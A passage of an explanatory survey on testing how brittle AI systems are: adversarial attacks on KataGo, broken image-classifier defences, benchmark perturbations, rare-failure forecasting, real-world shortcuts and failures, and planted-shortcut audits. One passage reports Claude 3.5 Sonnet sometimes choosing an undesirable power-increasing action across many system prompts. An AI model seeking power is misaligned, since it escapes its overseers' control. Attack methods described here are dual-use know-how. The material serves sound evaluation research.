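KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A network from May 2023 then won all 50 test games against the original adversary, using only 32 visits per move. But after more training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against that May 2023 network, even when the network used 4,096 visits per move.

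In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one of the others, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which examines the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

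| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
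| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. All the other attacks are variations on the ring. People find these variations much alike and about equally easy to stop, but what KataGo had learned about one often did not help it against the next.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's visits rose from 4,096 to 65,536. In the nine-round experiment, each repaired version won at least 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, so a tester who reran only that attack would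 have concluded that the repair worked.

Because the vision transformer also lost, the original network type cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they did not test this directly. A program that trains only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing both designs greatly reduced the existing ring adversary's success rate, which had averaged about 70%. But Tseng and colleagues describe that design as more robust but still vulnerable, and no later published test seems to show a Go program withstanding newly trained adversaries.

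Similar searches work in cooperative games, but the tester has to exclude partners that sabotage the game, since any team does badly if one partner refuses to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a search method designed to avoid such partners. In the cooking game Overcooked, a program trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner the method found.

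### Defences that stopped only the standard attacks

Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, can mislabel a picture when its pixels are changed too slightly for a person to notice. The usual way to search for such changes is to follow the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that most increases the classifier's error. By 2018, many papers had proposed defences that seemed to withstand this method.

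Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless, so searches that used it missed damaging input changes that still existed. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using attacks tailored to each defence.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. A slight change in brightness usually alters none of the digits and occasionally flips one, so the search has no slope, or gradient, to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended classifier unchanged but replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. This reduced accuracy from 50% under the original attack to 0%. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its inventors'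 strongest attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed a broader attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over such choices and reduced accuracy to 0%.

The thermometer results had already contained a warning sign. When the inventors combined their encoding with training on attacked pictures, accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but only 67% on damaging pictures made for a different model. An attacker with full knowledge of the system should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box search must have been stuck. The fitted attack later reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%.

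Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a weak search. Random changes may break the system where the search does not, or allowing larger changes may not produce more failures. Testers of language models can use the first check by spending the same number of attempts on random edits. If random edits cause as many failures as the search, the search adds nothing.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 later defences, even though the inventors had tried to test their own work with attacks tailored to it. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and the researchers concluded that designing such attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) now tests whether language-model agents can write the attacks themselves.

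When a search fails to break a system, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on how strong the search was. The result doesn't support the 3/n bound, because the inputs tried are not a random sample. A tester who reports a failed search should state which changes the search could make, what access it had to the system, how many attempts it made, and whether anyone adapted it to that system.

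### Edits that break one model and spare the others

Search can also distort comparisons between models. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* (ICML 2026) describes a search for small edits to MMLU questions that make one target model fail while reference models keep their answers. Accuracy fell by 38 to 44 percentage points for the three targets, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, and by at most 4 points for the reference models.

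The figure for the reference models is less informative than it looks, because the search discarded edits that changed their answers. Models that played no part in the search are a better check, and they lost at most 10 points. At least 28 points of each target's loss were therefore specific to that model, which is enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores. The choice of edits can therefore largely determine which model ranks first. A tester who tunes variants against one model and then uses them to rank several will put that model at an unfair disadvantage, even unintentionally.

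Some of the edits were fairer than others. Gemma failed after mild changes, such as near-synonyms and different capitalisation, but Qwen more often failed when a substitution corrupted a key technical term. The other models' success suggests that the damaged questions were still answerable, though a model that had memorised the original question might also have answered correctly. Dubrovsky and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a language model to write paraphrases that would make an older Qwen model fail. When they relaxed the requirement to leave the other models unaffected, the paraphrases often drifted from the original meaning.

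Ordinary rewording rarely affects rankings this much. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, also from ICML 2026, reports Kendall correlations above 0.9 between rankings across 264,761 paraphrased questions, so fewer than 5% of pairs of models changed order. It also reports that two models with perfect scores differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to paraphrasing. A leaderboard can therefore be a fair guide to average performance without showing large differences in how easily its models break.

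### Estimating failures too rare to see

Finding a failure does not show how often it will happen in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. They propose extrapolating from near misses instead.

For each test input, they measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it is tiny. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$, then for many distributions the top end follows a straight line:

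$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst input's score in a much larger set. On this line, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the worst input's failure probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the worst input in 100 has a failure probability of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.01. Then $-\log_{10} p$ falls from 3 to 2, a ratio of two-thirds, so the forecast is $10^{-4/3}$, or about 0.05, for 10,000 inputs and $10^{-8/9}$, or about 0.13, for 100,000.

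In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions such as "you are a sales assistant". The model chose between two actions, one of them undesirable, such as one that would increase its own power. The researchers used results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the undesirable choice among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the error rose to 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the undesirable choice more likely than the other, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

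In their main experiments, which concerned the probability of particular unwanted outputs, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average.

The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test set contains every kind of input that matters. Suppose one input in 5,000 is of a kind that often causes failure. A test set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while a million uses will contain about 200. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a failure of this general sort on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. For all 11 models they tested, the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive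 word was higher than forecast. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times the forecast. They suggest training models to make the forecast more accurate, which cut its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

Other methods combine search with a running estimate of probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. Suppose a tester draws 100 random prompts, keeps the ten with the longest answers, and makes small changes to those until there are 100 prompts whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of the ten. Each round raises the minimum length to one that only a tenth of the previous prompts reached. If, after three rounds, 20 of the 100 prompts produce answers long enough to count as failures,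 the estimated probability of failure is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or one in 5,000. This takes about 400 prompts, and 400 random ones would probably have included no failures.

Eshra and colleagues found such failures in 10 open models as well as in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a program generates their prompts by picking tokens with a random formula, and real requests probably look very different. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in use. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) focus on the model's answers rather than its prompts, and spend more of their runs on partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

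*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, one common method of searching over inputs often finds no trigger, so its estimate is exactly zero. A tester should treat that zero as a failed search, because the true rate may be small but still matter over a billion uses.

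## Comparing test results with performance in real use

A system can pass every artificial test and still fail in use, because testers can only make the changes they think of. To check whether a good result holds up, they can collect new data independently, try the system on data from another site, watch real users work with it, or study records of incidents after release.

### Artificial and natural changes to pictures

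The founding study of this question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. All the models sorted photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and developers had built or trained 86 of them specifically to be robust.

The artificial changes altered existing pictures with 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, as well as changes of artistic style and deliberate attacks on the pixels. The natural changes came from seven test sets of unaltered pictures. One, ImageNetV2, was a new set of photographs that other researchers had gathered to reproduce the ImageNet test. Another contained neighbouring video frames that look alike to people.

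More accurate models usually do better on new pictures too, so Taori and colleagues measured how far each model exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They call this effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed pictures, and $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on the changed pictures expected of an ordinary model that scores $x$ on the standard test. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test score 68% on the changed pictures. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 73% on the changed pictures then has an effective robustness of 73 − 68 = 5 points.

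Robustness to the artificial changes barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance in effective robustness (0.24²). People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the models' lower scores on the new photographs fit the definition of brittleness.

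Robustness to blur and to changes in brightness correlated more strongly with performance on new collections than average robustness across all the artificial changes did. But models trained on blurred or brightened pictures had little effective robustness on those collections. A tester can therefore treat a bad blur score as a warning, but training a model to improve that score may not help in real use.

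Training against attacks produced effective robustness on the video frames, averaging 6.7 points on one set. But it lowered ordinary accuracy so much that models of one common design scored 8.5 points lower on that set's hardest frames than the same design without the training. More varied training data was the only remedy that helped with several natural changes, but it helped only a little. At best, it reduced the accuracy lost on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data had no effective robustness.

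Research from about the same time supports most of this. Taori and colleagues report that Djolonga and colleagues reached similar conclusions with 40 models, and that Belinkov and Bisk had earlier found little transfer between artificial and natural word substitutions in text. However, Hendrycks and colleagues found that training models on artificially altered pictures helped them recognise objects in paintings and sculptures. Taori and colleagues tested this method combined with a related one and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Training on artificial changes can therefore prepare a model for some natural changes but not others. The weak gains from extra data were found in models from 2020 and earlier. OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, lost much less accuracy on several of these test sets.

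The same method can check a brittleness test for language models. A tester measures how much accuracy each model loses on the artificial variants and on independently collected questions, adjusts both losses for the model's ordinary accuracy, and calculates the correlation between them. This requires many models, because with only eight, two unrelated measures will show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about a fifth of the time.

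The new data should also come from a process that doesn't involve any of the models under test. The ImageNet-A test set contains only photographs that one model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified, and it mostly captured the weaknesses of that generation of models. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

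### X-rays from other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that AI could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their X-rays of infected patients from one source and all their other X-rays from another, so the AI could tell the two sets apart by any difference between the sources rather than by signs of the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way. Their images of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the rest from a single American hospital. The network did very well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

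The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a model that fell from 1.0 to 0.75 would lose half of its advantage over guessing.

They then tried to rule out other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks lost as much performance. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish patient as infected only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in the X-ray, so mild Spanish cases that didn't show up on X-rays weren't the cause.

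DeGrave and colleagues looked for the shortcut by mapping which parts of each image influenced the network most. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the markers labeling the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's, the network's estimated odds of infection fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of an image, where they tended to be in the infected patients' X-rays, also raised the estimated odds.

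Testing at another hospital can still miss a shortcut if both hospitals share it. The difference in patients' positions also appeared in the Spanish data, so some of the network's performance there may have come from body position. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease. A tester should therefore follow a good result at a second site with variants made by edits like the marker swap.

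A drop in performance at a new site isn't always due to a shortcut, either. The Urdu fake-news detector that judged articles by length did very badly on a second collection, but Haroon also trained a model on that second collection, where length was a poor clue to whether an article was fake. That model's F1 still fell from 0.954 on held-out articles from the second collection to 0.771 on the first. Data from elsewhere usually differ in several ways, and some of those differences make the task harder for any system.

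*A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of COVID-19* (2022) found that only 7 of 23 studies ran the basic check of testing their system on an independent dataset, including 1 of the 11 that used chest X-rays. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that a system could infer the diagnosis from image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled. Three datasets compiled by medical professionals showed neither shortcut, so careful collection can avoid at least these two.

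### Members of the public asking for medical advice

Even a test on data from a new site leaves out the person using the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

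When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better than these people at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do.

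The table shows where some of the performance was lost. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

On average, the share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition was about 26 percentage points lower when participants, rather than the researchers, described the symptoms. The share in which the participant's final answer included a relevant condition was at least another 34 points lower. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were little better at picking out the relevant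 suggestions than someone choosing at random.

Brittleness in the model explains only part of the gap between test results and real use. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and in 7 of those the user added more symptoms later. A doctor would ask for the missing details, so the failure is partly the model's if it answers without asking. A user ignoring a correct suggestion is a different problem, although a clearer answer might have helped.

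One pair of conversations looks more like brittleness. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each message got a single reply, so the different advice could be due to the small difference in wording or to chance.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the medical exam benchmark MedQA would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 of its questions, about conditions that matched the scenarios. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

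Simulated users were little better at predicting how real users would perform. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

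How hard a scenario was for simulated patients was only weakly related to how hard it was for real people when the task was choosing an action, and no relationship was detected when the task was naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because each model was tested on ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The evidence is stronger that simulated patients scored higher than real people. A company that tested its medical assistant only with simulated patients would have overestimated, by at least 26 percentage points, how often real people named a relevant condition.

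### Waymo's cars and closed freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis show how a rare condition can cause failures even after extensive testing. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to its announcement *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). It had already driven millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, and had used closed courses and simulations to prepare for rare events.

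Five months later, the cars began driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix on April 11 and 19 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026) reports that Waymo found seven more cases in the San Francisco Bay Area and restricted freeway driving. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

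Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes this sequence. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

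Millions of test miles may include few examples of a particular hazard. Suppose a car comes to a closed ramp once every 100,000 freeway miles. Two million freeway miles of testing would include about 20 closed ramps. If the car handled all 20 correctly, its chance of failing at the next one could still be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. Testers therefore need to count how often the system has met each important condition, not just how far it has driven.

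The failures don't mean that Waymo's cars have a poor safety record overall. The company reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. A summary from IIHS, the insurance institute that ran the study, puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81% (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

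The 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles. Allowing for chance variation in a count of that size, the true reduction is roughly 60 to 75%, if the comparison with human drivers is otherwise fair. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

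Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years. Their result is good evidence about city streets but doesn't cover closed freeway ramps. The cars can be much safer than people on average and still fail in a situation that most drivers would handle.

### The limits of evidence from real use

Evidence from real use often arrives too late to guide a release. Passengers had been riding on freeways for five months before the first events in the recall report. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in 2026, when much newer models were available. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people who use them will get better results.

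Software updates make old evidence harder to use. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. An update can also introduce a new fault. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a school bus but drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) limits the recall to software released on or after August 20 and before November 5. Averaging over several years of driving would have made an 11-week fault almost invisible, but Waymo's own monitoring found the event.

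Comparisons in real use are also confounded, meaning that something other than the system may explain a difference. Teoh and colleagues matched the places, years and types of road, but could not match the time of day with the mileage data they had for human drivers. If Waymo's cars drive more at quiet hours, some of their advantage comes from lighter traffic. Randomised trials avoid most of this problem, but the participants in the one on medical advice were acting out scenarios and weren't ill or frightened.

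Incident records are also limited to failures that somebody noticed and reported. In the United States, drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injury. Until the rules changed in 2025, companies with driverless cars had to report even trivial contact, so a raw comparison would have made their cars look worse than they were. To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 reports, leaving 977 incidents, and excluded those that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then read descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that people would have reported about 22% of them to the police. That judgement is partly subjective, and the researchers say the method can't keep up as the number of incidents grows.

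Outside transport, many failures leave no record. Someone who follows bad medical advice and recovers anyway will probably never report it, and a missed infection stays unknown unless another test finds it. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is sound.

Even a complete list of failures doesn't give a failure rate. The 13 events in the recall would be alarming if the cars had met 20 closed ramps and much less so if they had met 20,000. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate. To measure how brittle its cars are at closed ramps, a company should log every closed ramp they meet, including those they handle correctly, along with the software version.

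## Planting a known weakness to see whether a test finds it

Checking a test's alarms by hand, as Cho and colleagues did, shows how many are false but not how many weaknesses the test missed. The direct way to measure both kinds of error is to build some systems with a known shortcut and others without it, then have a tester run the test on all of them without knowing which is which.

### How to plant a shortcut

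In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in models that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. In one version of the training data, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. A model trained on this version can identify that group by the tag alone, while a model trained on the original images has to use the bones themselves.

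Next, the researchers must check that the model really uses the shortcut, because a model can ignore a cue in its training data. Let $x$ be an image without the tag, $x^{+}$ the same image with the tag added, and $c$ the label that goes with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measure how often adding the tag switches the model's answer to $c$:

$$\text{reliance} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = c \,\big|\, f(x) \neq c\big)$$

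A model counted as relying on the shortcut if this score was above 0.85, and as clean if the score was below 0.1 for every label and every shortcut in the study. Models between the two limits were in neither group.

Researchers then calculate the test's detection rate, which is the share of shortcut models it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models it flags. They must not count a model as a miss if it was trained on the tag but ignored it. They should also train several copies of each kind of model, since copies that differ only in their random seed can differ greatly in brittleness.

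### Laughter, wind and other planted sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, followed most of these steps with models that recognise sounds. They chose five target sounds and paired each with a companion, such as laughter for applause. They trained one model on data in which every applause clip included laughter and another on data in which none did. Doing the same for the other four targets gave ten models in total.

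The test being evaluated has three stages. First, a program silences short stretches of a clip to measure how much each affects the tested model's answer, and keeps the most influential tenth. Next, six audio models describe the sounds in those stretches. Finally, a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts, and the program keeps those that at least three of the six audio models support.

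The table covers the five models trained with a companion sound. The score is the average of the share of target clips the model recognised and the share of other clips it correctly rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

| Target and companion | Score with companion (%) | Score without it (%) | Concepts the test reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3 | 86.8 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 89.7 | 76.7 | Male speech, car engine |
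| Liquid, female speech | 84.7 | 57.9 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 88.9 | 71.3 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1 | 79.7 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four models did significantly worse without the companion sound and the dog model did not (p = 0.433), so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that only those four had learned the shortcut. The test clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", although a person could have identified the sound by listening to the clips. It named no companion sound for the dog model or the five clean models, so the researchers report no false alarms.

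The evidence that the bird model learned to rely on wind is weaker than it looks in the table. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and the clean bird model also scored higher on the windy ones (84.5% against 76.2%). About 8 points of the 18-point gap may therefore be due to the windy recordings being easier. The remaining 9 or so could be due to chance, because each score is uncertain by 5 to 8 points. The same correction increases the gap for applause, because the clean model scored lower on the clips with laughter.

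The claim of no false alarms also depends on knowing what was planted. For the clean applause model, the test reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as applause. An examiner who didn't know that laughter was the planted sound might have flagged that model, perhaps correctly, because 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels. The program searched without being given the answer, but the scoring compared its output with the known companion sound. In a fully blind study, people would have had to decide which models to reject without knowing what was planted.

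The samples are also small. With three clear detections out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Finding no false alarms in six models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

### Documented shortcuts in text

Shortcuts documented in earlier research can partly replace planted ones. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used this approach to evaluate a program that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. They chose BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, because earlier studies had established which shortcuts each model uses.

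First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short computer rules, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The program keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. The model being tested may not use these patterns, so GPT-4o then edits sentences to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The program reports a shortcut if the tested model's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

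The search produced ten patterns. The editing step confirmed nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and the result was the same for three random seeds. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had an odds ratio of 10 for contradiction, but neither model relied on it. A tester who looked only at the data would have reported it as a shortcut.

There is some independent evidence that the confirmed patterns mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on them and tested it on HANS, which has items like the one about the doctor and the lawyer. Its accuracy rose by 12.58 points to 65%.

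As a control, the researchers ran the program on BERT models that judge whether a review is positive. Words such as "wonderful" are legitimate evidence of a positive review, so the program should find no shortcuts. It confirmed none of five candidate patterns on one dataset and none of eight on another. With only thirteen candidates tested, the false-alarm rate could still be about 20%, and the researchers ran this control with only one random seed.

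Faulty edits could cause false alarms. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, the original label was still correct for 94. If the other 6% changed the correct label and the model correctly followed each change, the average probability it gives the original label would fall by up to 6 points, twice the threshold. Average falls in the control were less than 1 point, so faulty edits did not cause a false alarm there.

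UNMASK can't give a true detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts these models use. It also finds only patterns that can be written as a rule about the text. Ravuru and Srivastava say that it can't detect topic or style, so it would probably miss the house style that identified the genuine articles in Verma's fake-news collection.

### Heat maps, training examples and activations

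Many of the tests that researchers evaluate with planted shortcuts are meant to explain a model's decisions. The most familiar kind, which DeGrave and colleagues used on X-rays, is a heat map of what influenced an answer. A program can make one by hiding parts of the input, as in the audio study, or by calculating how the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly.

A heat map can't highlight a feature that is missing from the image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, showed this by adding a red square to the corner of every sheep picture in a training set of sheep and cows. The model learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep as cows when it was missing. For one such mistake, a heat map highlighted mainly the sheep, which gave no hint that the missing square was the cause.

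Tracing the decision back to the training images did reveal it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's error on an image, which gives the direction in which the model's internal numbers would have to change to increase that error fastest. Bacha and George compare the gradients for a training image and a test image:

$$S = \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert}$$

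A score near 1 means learning from the training image helps with the test image, and a score near −1 means it hurts. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square. A heat map of what made those images influential highlighted the square.

In a second experiment, Bacha and George put a coloured patch on between 0 and 100% of the dog pictures in a training set, using 17 proportions. They then added the patch to pictures of ships. As the proportion of patched dog pictures rose, the model labelled more of these ships as dogs, and the maps of influential training images concentrated more on the patch. Varying the proportion lets researchers see how strong a shortcut must be before a method detects it. But Bacha and George knew where the patch was and chose test pictures that contained it, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone would find the shortcut unaided.

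Other methods examine activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its answer. To test for a hospital tag, an examiner collects activations from images with and without the tag and finds the direction $v$ that separates them. If $a$ is the activation for a new image, the model's sensitivity to the tag is

$$\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$$

A large positive value means that moving the activation towards "tag" raises the model's score for the label. But the examiner has to suspect the tag before they can collect the two sets of images.

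Grouping heat maps is one way to search for shortcuts without suspecting a particular one. If a model recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright notice, the maps should fall into two groups, which a person can then inspect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tried this on image sets in which a planted cue matched the label 98% of the time. Each training set had 800 images, so only eight from each class broke the pattern. They report that the method struggled with complex features and with such severe imbalance. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer grouping method that separates several shortcut patterns within a dataset, but the examiner must name the suspected attribute in advance.

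Activations have so far been a weak guide to brittleness in language models. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 677 school mathematics problems, changing names or rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars". They measured how the difference between the activations for the original and altered versions grew as the text passed through the network. The best measure predicted which answers would go wrong with an AUC of 0.679, where guessing gives 0.5. It also requires running the model on both versions, after which a tester can simply compare the answers.

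### Shortcuts the examiner does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help an examiner who doesn't know what to look for. They planted the hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and they used the hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dog breeds. They tested heat maps, concept scores based on activations, and lists of influential training images.

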